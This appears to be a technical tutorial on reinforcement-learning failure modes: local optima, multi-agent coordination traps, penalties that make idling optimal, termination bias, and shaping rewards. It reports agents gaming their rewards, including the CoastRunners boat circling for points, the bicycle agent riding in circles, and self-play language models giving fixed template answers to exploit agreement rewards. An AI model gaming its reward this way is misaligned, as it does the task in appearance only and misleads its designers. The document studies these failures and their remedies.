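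Nobody measured the returns of the policies around this one, so it may have been a local optimum or just a very flat region. Some arithmetic shows how a local optimum could arise. Suppose the robot skips the backflip with probability $p$, which costs it 1 in reward, and then manages to run with probability $q$, which gains it 10. Compared with always flipping, its return changes by

$$p\,(10q - 1).$$

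If $q = 0.05$, each attempt loses 0.5 on average, so training lowers $p$. The robot then gets fewer chances to practise running, and $q$ hardly improves. At $p = 0$, no small change helps, because raising $p$ lowers the reward and raising $q$ has no effect.

Using a larger network does not remove this trap, because skipping the backflip loses reward whenever $q$ is below 0.1, however many weights the network uses to compute $p$ and $q$. A common objection is that bad local optima are rare in large neural networks, since a local optimum requires that no direction in weight space lead upwards, and among millions of directions at least one usually does. This is a reasonable explanation of why large image classifiers seldom get stuck, but here the trap comes from the behaviour itself.

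Even where an upward direction exists, the agent's data determine how steep it is. For a policy with a separate logit for each action in each state, Mei and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time, suitably discounted, that the policy spends in state $s$. For a state the agent never reaches, that share is zero and so is the gradient. Their convergence guarantee for multi-step tasks therefore requires training to start in every state with some probability, and they construct a task where dropping this condition creates a true trap. For the cheetah, that suggests starting some episodes in mid-run, so that $q$ can rise even while $p$ is zero.

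The supervised comparison by Schaul and colleagues is the most direct answer to the objection. When a teacher supplied the answers, the same weights interfered with each other just as much, but there were no plateaus or saddle points. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) found policy optimisation hard even with exact gradients, so data are not the only difficulty. In some tasks, more random policies made optimisation easier by connecting separate local optima.

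### Cooperating agents that settle for less

The cheetah's arithmetic also applies when $p$ and $q$ belong to different agents. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Even agents with identical interests can end up in a bad one. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the climbing game, in which agents A and B choose at the same time and both receive the number in the table:

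| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But when B chooses at random, A earns an average of −6.3 from a0, −7.7 from a1 and 3.7 from a2. When A chooses at random, B earns an average of −6.3 from b0, −5.7 from b1 and 1.7 from b2. Both agents therefore start with their third action and receive 5. B then discovers that b1 earns 6 against a2, and A discovers that a1 earns 7 against b1. They keep playing a1 and b1. If either agent alone tries its first action, both get −30. If B mixes b0 and b1, a0 becomes A's best choice only once B plays b0 at least 77 percent of the time.

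*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine modern algorithms on 25 rounds of this game. Four methods based on PPO and its relative A2C scored 175 out of a possible 275 with every random seed, exactly 7 per round. Two of the four used a critic with information about both agents, but they scored the same as the others. Independent Q-learners had the best average, 195. In a related game, two joint choices give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and a failed attempt at coordination can bring a penalty. All nine algorithms got 10 per round, or almost exactly that, when there was no penalty, but only about 2 when the penalty was 25 or more.

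Game theorists call the safe choice *risk-dominant* because it does well when the partner is unpredictable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that agents that explore and learn independently settle on this choice under a wide range of conditions. A partner's exploration makes riskier actions with higher potential rewards look bad, and by the time that exploration fades, both agents have stopped trying them.

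One remedy is optimism. Claus and Boutilier had agents judge each action by its payoff if the partner responded in the best way, weighted by how likely that response was. With a penalty of 10, these agents reached the best outcome every time, while ordinary learners sometimes settled for the safe outcome. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a small grid world where missing a meeting point carries a penalty of 10. But when rewards are random, an optimistic agent can mistake a lucky reward for the result of good teamwork.

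Agents can also coordinate by making their intentions visible. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), each agent's policy is a computer program that can respond to the other's. In a published run of the climbing game, both programs committed to the first action and earned a reward of 11.

### Teammates that stop contributing

When agents share one reward, an agent may learn to do nothing because a teammate already does most of the work. Suppose one robot completes a delivery alone 90 percent of the time, and a second robot's help would raise that to 92 percent. The second robot would need roughly 1,600 attempts with its help and as many without to detect the difference reliably. If its effort also incurs a penalty of more than 0.02, with a completed delivery worth 1, doing nothing becomes its best response.

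An algorithm called COMA tries to isolate each agent's contribution. Its advantage for agent $i$ is

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ contains everyone else's part of it. The sum is what the team could expect if the others acted as they did and agent $i$ chose afresh from its policy. This removes credit for the teammate's work, but it requires an accurate critic over joint actions. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's advantages were very noisy and that it was among the weakest methods on most tasks.

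All the agents in a team can also stop contributing. In a minimum-effort game, everyone's benefit depends on the member who works least. Suppose each agent receives 2 if all work and 0 otherwise, and loses 1 by working. If each of ten agents works with probability $q$, working raises an agent's expected reward only if $2q^9 > 1$, so $q$ must exceed about 0.93. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested language models on games including one of this kind, and found that optimising for the group's welfare could make them more cooperative without always making the team more successful. In another game, where a project goes ahead only if contributions reach a set total, the agents reached it more often but also contributed more than was needed.

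### Opponents that go round in circles

Competing agents may never settle. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself. Suppose it is learning rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and always learns the best reply to its latest version. It moves from rock to paper to scissors, each version beating the one before, and after three rounds of training it is back at rock. Its average score against an identical copy is always zero, so that score can't show whether it is improving, but matches against older versions would show the cycle.

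Training against a pool of past opponents slows the cycle. Against an even mix of rock and paper, the best reply is still paper, which earns 0.5 on average. Scissors becomes the best reply only when paper makes up more than two thirds of the pool. As the pool grows, each switch takes longer and the mix approaches one third of each action, which no opponent can exploit. This is *fictitious play*, in which a player responds to the observed frequencies of its opponent's past actions. Only the average over the pool is guaranteed to approach this mix, so keeping just the latest checkpoint would lose it. The newest policy may still play a single action and lose to the right reply.

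Pools don't work in every game. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) recounts that fictitious play never settles in a game devised by Shapley, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Enough random exploration can make Q-learning converge in that game. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that an idealised form of Q-learning converges with any positive amount of exploration in games where gains and losses cancel out, including rock-paper-scissors. Because the agents keep some randomness, they reach only an approximation of the Nash equilibrium.

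### Language models that set their own problems

In self-play for language models, a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver*, often the same model, answers them. Without an answer key, the solver may be rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own attempts. Once nearly all attempts give the same wrong answer, any attempt that differs earns nothing, even if it is correct. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained this way for a long time ignored the question and gave a fixed template answer. This behavior is optimal under the reward as written, so fixing it requires changing the reward or filtering the data.

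In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that strictly filtering which generated problems entered training kept self-play stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on agreement among the solver's attempts. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. Giving the proposer access to correct answers made the collapse faster when the solver still earned reward for agreement, because cleaner problems made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree.

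The proposer can cause a stall in other ways. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that traces the plateau in long self-play runs to proposers that exploit their own reward. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model's outputs lost variety during self-play, but more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer. That comparison does not show whether freezing the proposer leads to a better solver, since a frozen proposer's problems may eventually become too easy to teach the solver anything.

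## Penalties that make idling or quitting the best choice

Designers often penalize a robot for every step, so that it hurries, or for effort, so that it moves smoothly. With either penalty, the robot can get a higher total reward by doing nothing than by attempting the task.

Suppose that walking to the target takes 100 steps at a cost of 0.1 each. The robot arrives with probability $p$ and earns 10. Otherwise it falls at the very end and loses 5. Trying is then worth

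$$-10 + 10p - 5(1-p) = -15 + 15p.$$

A robot that drops to the ground at once loses only the 5, so quitting pays better until $p$ exceeds two thirds. A beginner that arrives once in ten attempts averages −13.5 by trying. With $N$ steps at a cost of $c$ each, a goal worth $G$ and a fall that costs $F$, trying beats quitting when

$$p > \frac{Nc}{G+F}.$$

If the penalty is for effort rather than time, the robot can also stand still until the episode ends and earn 0. Trying has an expected return of 0 when $p = 1$ and less than 0 otherwise, so it never beats standing still. Raising the goal reward to 20 would make trying the better choice when $p > 0.6$.

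A harsher penalty for falling discourages quitting but encourages idling. If the penalty rises from 5 to 40, the robot penalized for time needs a success rate of only 0.2 before trying beats quitting. For the robot penalized for effort, with a goal reward of 20, the success rate at which trying beats standing still rises from 0.6 to 0.83.

### A trap or a bad reward

When the robot is penalized for time, quitting is not the optimal policy, because a robot that always arrives earns 0 and one that quits earns −5. A robot that keeps quitting has therefore stalled. As with the cheetah on its back, training makes attempts rarer while $p$ is below two thirds, so the robot gets less of the practice that would raise $p$.

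When the robot is penalized for effort and reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, standing still is optimal under that reward function, so better exploration won't help.

One way to tell whether idling is the best choice under the reward or only a local optimum is to take a policy that already does the task and continue training it on the full reward. If it keeps doing the task and earns more than the idle policy, idling was a local optimum where unskilled agents got stuck. If it drifts back to idling, the reward probably favours idling, though an unstable update could also have ruined the policy. Researchers have seen simulated pedestrians drift back to idling and simulated robots keep their skill.

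### Ending the episode early

Simulations of walking robots usually end an episode when the robot falls, to avoid simulating its time on the floor. Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted the effect of a similar rule on their pendulum, whose policy has a single weight, $\theta$. Ending the episode once the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians removed the false optimum in which it hangs down, because it never got that far. But each step still carried a penalty, so a new dip in the total penalty appeared at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes the pendulum over and ends the episode sooner.

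A *survival bonus*, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends, removed the new dip. Replacing each squared cost $x^2$ with a reward of $e^{-x^2}$, which is always positive, also removed it. However, in separate tests that searched directly for good sequences of torques, the search progressed more slowly with these rewards than with the original costs.

The effect of a survival bonus depends on its size. For the robot that loses 0.1 per step, a bonus of 0.1 cancels the penalty, and trying beats an immediate fall at any $p$ above zero. But standing still now earns 0, which beats trying until $p$ exceeds one third. If the bonus is 0.2 and episodes last up to 1,000 steps, idling becomes optimal, because standing still earns 100 while walking to the target and ending the episode earns 20. Survival bonuses therefore suit tasks such as balancing, where staying up is the aim, better than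 tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

Some programs for training legged robots instead clip negative totals at zero, replacing each step's reward $r$ with $\max(r, 0)$. In the walking example, this removes the per-step penalties and the penalty for falling, so trying is worth $10p$ and quitting is worth 0. Clipping also hides how negative a total was. If a step earns 0.3 for forward speed and loses 0.5 for rough movement, its clipped reward is 0, and it would still be 0 if the movement were four times as rough. An agent early in training, whose steps nearly all have negative totals, therefore gets almost no learning signal from the penalties. Clipping also removes the pressure to hurry, because a slow walk is penalized no more than a fast one.

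### When the end of an episode is worth zero

The choice between quitting and carrying on depends on what the end of an episode is worth, and most software sets that to zero without the designer having to choose it. Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward changes the return of an $n$-step episode by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if episodes never end or all have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. If the agent can affect the episode length $n$, a positive constant encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other rewards, a penalty of 0.1 per step gives a return of −10 for continuing forever and 0 for stopping immediately.

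*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias in methods that learn their reward from expert demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with $D$. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Another, $\log D$, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early.

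A task with three states shows the effect of the positive version. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives $D = 1/2$ for the move from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ for the move to the goal and $D = 0$ for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns

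$$0.69 + 0.99 \cdot 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

and the loop earns

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \cdot 0.69 + 0.99^3 \cdot 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The agent earns more by delaying its arrival, although the discriminator correctly recognises the step back as wrong.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action and trained a simulated one-legged hopper on the resulting constant reward. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because staying upright is most of what a beginner has to learn in that task. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

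Their remedy treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and learns a reward for it. If that reward is $r_{\text{end}}$ per step, finishing an episode adds

$$\gamma r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{end}}$$

to the reward for the last action, where the usual software adds zero.

The discriminator can now reward the agent for finishing when the expert finishes, and penalise it for finishing when the expert keeps going. With this change, the arm learned both block tasks from human demonstrations.

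*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the remedy needs extra code around each environment. The remedy also has trouble when episodes can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that only some endings may count as completing the task, so an agent that learns to value endings in general may choose one that doesn't.

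*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of small tests for the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the agent should keep the episode going, while in EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so it should end the episode immediately. Two implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Either test alone would therefore have given a perfect score to at least one biased implementation.

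### Pedestrians that stand still

Idling becomes the main danger when the agent can't end the episode except by succeeding. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to walk as people do, which they took to mean using as little energy as possible. Their basic model gives the energy a person uses per second, for each kilogram of body weight, as

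$$e_s + e_w v^2,$$

where $v$ is the walking speed, $e_s$ is typically 2.23 and $e_w$ is typically 1.26. The first term is a charge for time and the second a charge for effort. Over a fixed distance, the most efficient speed is $v^* = \sqrt{e_s/e_w}$, about 1.3 metres per second, which is close to the speed people choose.

The obvious reward is the negative of the energy the pedestrian uses until it arrives or time runs out, which penalizes both time and effort. An untrained pedestrian wanders and rarely arrives. It hasn't yet learned to reduce the time penalty by arriving sooner, but it can reduce the effort penalty by slowing down, so it ends up standing still.

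Standing still can also be optimal. At speed $v^*$ the two terms are equal, so walking uses energy twice as fast as standing. If the distance is $d$ and the time limit is $T$, walking costs $2e_s d/v^*$ and standing costs $e_s T$. Walking is cheaper only when

$$T > \frac{2d}{v^*}.$$

Walking is therefore better than idling only if the episode lasts more than twice as long as the walk. With the 20-second limit that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, pedestrians should walk only if their goal is less than about 13 metres away.

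Discounting shortens that distance because the penalties for walking come at the start and the benefit comes at the end. If $\gamma = 0.99$ applies to each 0.1-second step, the benefit in the last seconds counts for little, and beyond about 8 metres standing still gives a higher return than walking at any speed.

Pedestrian agents trained with an energy penalty and nothing to guide them towards the goal stood still in all five test scenes. Their final scores, where lower is better, were between 450 and 464. Agents that first learned to reach their goals without speeding, and only then received the energy penalty along with a shaping reward for progress, scored between 58 and 111.

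A further experiment shows that discounting, as well as lack of skill, caused the idling, because it made standing still optimal. In a scene where 40 pedestrians cross a circle, agents that could already reach their goals continued training on energy use alone. They went back to standing still with a discount factor of 0.99, but without discounting they kept walking and performed as well as agents that still had the shaping reward.

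Training without a discount would remove this optimum if episodes were long enough, but it is less stable. Longer episodes alone would slow data collection without solving the problem, because with this discount standing still is the best choice beyond about 11 metres, however long the episode lasts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried penalizing each pedestrian at the end for the energy it would have needed to finish. When they based the penalty on the ideal walking speed, it was so lenient that agents learned to approach slowly and accept it. Basing it on each agent's own average speed worked better, but without the shaping reward many agents still failed to arrive.

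### A robot that waits until the last moment

Discounting can also make an agent put off a task it will eventually do. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target up to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. They rewarded it for being near the target only during the last second, but penalised torque, collisions and jerky movement throughout. The robot learned to wait and then run at the last moment. Waiting postpones the penalties for walking, so discounting shrinks them, while the task reward arrives at the same time either way. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot stood nearly still more than half a metre from the target.

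They accepted this complication because rewarding the robot only at the end gives it much more freedom in how it moves. If a robot earns reward at every moment for matching a set speed, it loses reward by slowing down before a jump. If only the final position counts, any route or gait that arrives in time earns the full task reward, and the penalties only affect which of these scores best. This works as long as the penalties for the whole walk add up to less than the final reward, since otherwise the robot would again score best by standing still.

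Rudin and colleagues compared this reward with two others, one for matching a commanded speed and one given at every step for being near the target. They measured the hardest terrain that each robot crossed in at least 95 percent of attempts.

| Terrain | Reward for matching speed | Position reward at every step | Position reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of stairs | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
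| Angle of slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The last two columns are the closest comparison, because their rewards differ only in when they are given. However, Rudin and colleagues did not tune the version that gave rewards at every step, so it may be able to perform better than these results show.

A late reward is harder for the critic to predict, because it depends on whether the robot will arrive seconds later without crashing. Changing only the random seed sometimes made a run fail. Rudin and colleagues doubled the amount of data per update, shortened episodes from 20 seconds to 6 and changed how the critic handled the time limit. Early in training, they also rewarded the robot for moving towards the target, and removed that reward once the robot had reached half of the maximum task reward.

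### Charging only for success

Giving every failure the same penalty is another way to avoid discouraging attempts. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to help tune designs such as the position of an antenna. At each step, the agent could call a slow, accurate simulator or rely on a fast approximation. Each call reduced the return by 1, so an agent that never called the simulator would earn the maximum return of 0, even if it never found a good design.

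Bakker and colleagues anticipated this and added a penalty at the end of every failed episode. If the agent may make at most $L$ calls and has made $l$ when it fails, the penalty is $L - l + 1$, so the total is always $-L-1$. With $L = 50$, any failure scores −51 and any success scores at least −50. If $k$ calls lead to success with probability $p$, making them is worth

$$-kp - 51(1-p),$$

which beats a certain −51 for every $p$ above zero. The cost of the calls matters only when the agent succeeds, so a beginner has no reason to give up. In exchange, the agent learns nothing from comparing one failure with another, even if one of them came much closer.

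The same reasoning applies to language models penalised for long answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a full solution takes 1,000 tokens and is correct 10 percent of the time, and a very short answer is always wrong. If every answer is penalised 0.0002 per token, the full solution has an expected reward of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which is worse than the short answer's reward of just below 0. If only correct answers are penalised, the full solution's expected reward is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, which is better than the short answer's reward of 0.

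*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. Rewarding it only in correct answers made the model's answers both shorter and more accurate. When wrong answers could also earn the brevity reward, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one, so the reward did not clearly separate correct answers from wrong ones.

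Applying the length penalty only to correct answers does not always protect accuracy, though. GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, so if four correct answers earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.8 and the longest answer gets a negative advantage despite being right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often reduces performance, even when wrong answers earn zero. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a large penalty brings the reward for long, correct answers close to zero. Accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs to solve the problems.

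Several methods therefore loosen the penalty when it starts to do harm. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL turns its penalty off whenever accuracy drops, and Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening correct answers to keep length from collapsing early in training.

*DLER* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy under length penalties to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty itself. Its training method simply cuts off long answers, but also normalises rewards over the whole batch, loosens PPO's clip and chooses training prompts more carefully. It shortened answers by more than 70 percent and was more accurate than earlier methods. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut the average response from 115 tokens to 17 on a task with only two possible answers, and accuracy rose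 from 88.7 to 91.9 percent. The paper suggests that such a penalty would be harder to balance for long pieces of writing.

### Models that stop using tools well

Designers also charge language models for calling search engines or running code, because each call takes time and money. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform charge can discourage tools on hard questions, where few attempts succeed and the model most needs help. Their alternative multiplies the reward of each attempt by

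$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of tool calls, $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number among the correct attempts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the extra calls in one correct attempt reduce the exponential to 0.5. If 14 of 16 attempts at the question succeeded, that attempt keeps 56 percent of its reward. If only 2 of 16 succeeded, it keeps 94 percent.

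Compared with GRPO, the full method reduced tool calls by 18 to 25 percent and raised average performance by 7 to 10 percent on three models. But it also barred tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts and changed the weights of individual tokens, so the gains can't be attributed to the gentler penalty alone. GRPO has no penalty for tool use, so the comparison also doesn't show that a uniform penalty makes models avoid tools.

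A model can receive a penalty on tool use that nobody wrote. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a version of GRPO in which every token of an attempt shares the advantage of the final answer. Suppose a correct attempt has two turns and 40 tokens of tool calls, and an incorrect one has four turns and 120 tokens of tool calls. The method balances advantages over turns, so each token of the correct attempt gets 1.41 and each token of the incorrect one gets −0.71. The total over the tool tokens is

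$$40 \cdot 1.41 - 120 \cdot 0.71 \approx -28.$$

Whenever incorrect attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones, tool calls get negative credit overall, even if every call worked and the mistake came later. Failed calls make this more likely, because models tend to retry after an error, and these retries occur more often in attempts that end with a wrong answer.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model improved at first, then became less accurate than a model trained without tools. It kept using tools about as often as before, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. The remedy raised the advantages of tool tokens until their average was no longer negative, rewarded tool use on questions where it helped, and kept training on calls from earlier successful attempts. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points for that model and by 4.6 for a smaller one.

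### Phasing penalties in

If penalties trap only beginners, the designer can wait until the agent is no longer a beginner. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, faced this choice with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Small penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movement, while large ones made the robot stand still. They multiplied every cost except those for the task itself by a factor $k$, which started at 0.3 and changed after each training iteration according to

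$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}.$$

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot therefore learns to move while the penalties are small and improves its gait as they grow. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the factor's starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations. The trained robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating the same machine's previous record of 1.2. Many other parts of the method contributed to that speed, including a learned model of the motors, so the record doesn't show how much phasing in the penalties helped.

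Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, added a penalty for large actions to 15 simulated control tasks. They trained one group of agents on the full reward throughout, while another group learned the task alone first and received the penalty later. With the strongest penalty, agents in the first group often failed to learn the task at all and earned most of their reward by keeping their actions small. Agents in the second group did the task as well or better in nearly all cases. In several tasks they also earned more under the full reward, which shows that the first group had got stuck idling there when a better policy was available.

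The benefit came from skill the agents had already acquired. Resetting the networks when the penalty was introduced made the results much worse, but discarding the stored experience made little difference. In a separate test with a mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues left out the collision penalty because early trials suggested it mainly hindered exploration.

The method adds the penalty once the policy's loss stays below a chosen threshold, but in some runs that never happened. Some successful policies also got worse after the penalty was added. Learning the task first can also teach bad habits. In one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' scenes, pedestrians had to let a car pass. Those that began without the energy penalty learned to rush in front of the car and had trouble unlearning it, so they finished with an average score of 111, where lower is better. Pedestrians that had the penalty from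 the start learned to wait and scored 85.

### When step penalties help

Charging for every step can also make learning much faster. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared rewards for a Q-learning agent in a row of 60 cells with the goal at the far end. They measured the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. When the gap is small, even slight errors in the estimates can make the agent choose wrongly. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the smallest gaps were:

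| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

A wrong move at the start delays reaching the goal by one step. With a reward at the goal, this delay lowers the return by $0.95^{59} - 0.95^{60} = 0.0024$. With a step penalty, it adds another penalty of 1, which lowers the return by $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$ after discounting. This reduction is 20 times as large, and in the experiments the agent learned correct actions much faster with the step penalty.

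Part of the step penalty's advantage is scale, since a goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap. The penalty also helps because of how it interacts with the agent's initial estimates. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning agents that start with every value at zero. If only the goal pays, all actions look equally good until the agent reaches it by chance, and the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step carries a penalty, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. The number of steps needed to reach the goal then grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

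The row of cells has no pit, and staying still is penalised as much as moving, so the agent can stop the penalties only by reaching the goal. Sowerby and colleagues also used an optimiser to design rewards for a small grid with lava and a goal. The optimiser set a penalty of 0.022 per step, a reward of 0.61 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for stepping into the lava, so an agent would have to wander for about 45 steps before its step penalties added up to the lava penalty.

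## Bonus rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

A robot that earns reward only on reaching its target may fall over in thousands of episodes without earning anything. Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for behaviour that tends to lead to completing the task. *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a guide for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a small reward for kicking the ball, which makes it more likely to discover that scoring is rewarded. The guide also warns that the intermediate reward can end up being worth more than the reward for the task itself.

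### Circling for points

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the agent could keep collecting the bonus without ever arriving.

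OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

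DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. However, the targets were already part of the game rather than a bonus OpenAI added, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Circling scored more than the boat could have scored by completing the course normally, so the agent was following its reward as written, like the agent that walked into a pit worth +20.

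### Why the agent keeps collecting the bonus

Depending on its size, a shaping reward can either encourage the wrong behaviour or leave the agent stalled. Suppose the walking robot earns 10 for reaching a target 100 steps away, plus 0.1 for every step that brings it closer. A successful walk earns 20. If the robot circles instead, about half its steps bring it closer, so it earns 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Circling is the better policy under this reward, so more training will only make the robot circle more reliably.

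With a limit of 300 steps, circling earns 15 points and a successful straight walk earns 20. But early in training, the robot may fall just before the target. If it reaches the target with probability $p$, walking straight earns $10 + 10p$ on average, which beats circling only when $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.1$, walking straight earns 4 points less than circling on average, so training makes the robot try it less often, and the robot stalls like the cheetah on its back.

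By this time the bonus is *saturated*, meaning that the robot collects nearly all that circling can give and every rollout earns about the same amount. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that under GRPO, giving every rollout the same bonus leaves the advantages unchanged. The bonus would therefore do no harm if the robot received it whatever it did. The robot stays stuck because it loses part of the bonus whenever it stops circling and can't yet earn enough from the task to make up for the loss.

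### A bonus that cancels out

The paper that Klassen's lecture presents, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes a form of bonus that gives an agent nothing for going in circles. The designer gives each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a rough score for how promising it is. For the robot, this could be minus the distance to the target. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

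$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Any other form of bonus can change the best policy in some task, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task's rewards and transitions.

To see why it works, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

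$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on entering each intermediate state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only the first and last potentials remain in the total bonus. If the last potential is zero, the bonuses change the return of every episode by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't affect this amount, so the policies keep their original ranking.

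A smaller version of Klassen's example has three states in a loop, A, B and C. The agent can move from A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. A naive bonus adds 3 for moving from A to B or from B to C. The potential-based version sets $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 3$ and $\Phi(C) = 6$, with zero at the goal. It adds the same 3 for each of those two moves but subtracts 6 when the agent leaves C.

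| Route from A | Return without a bonus | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 98 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| 100 laps, then the goal | −202 | 404 | −202 |

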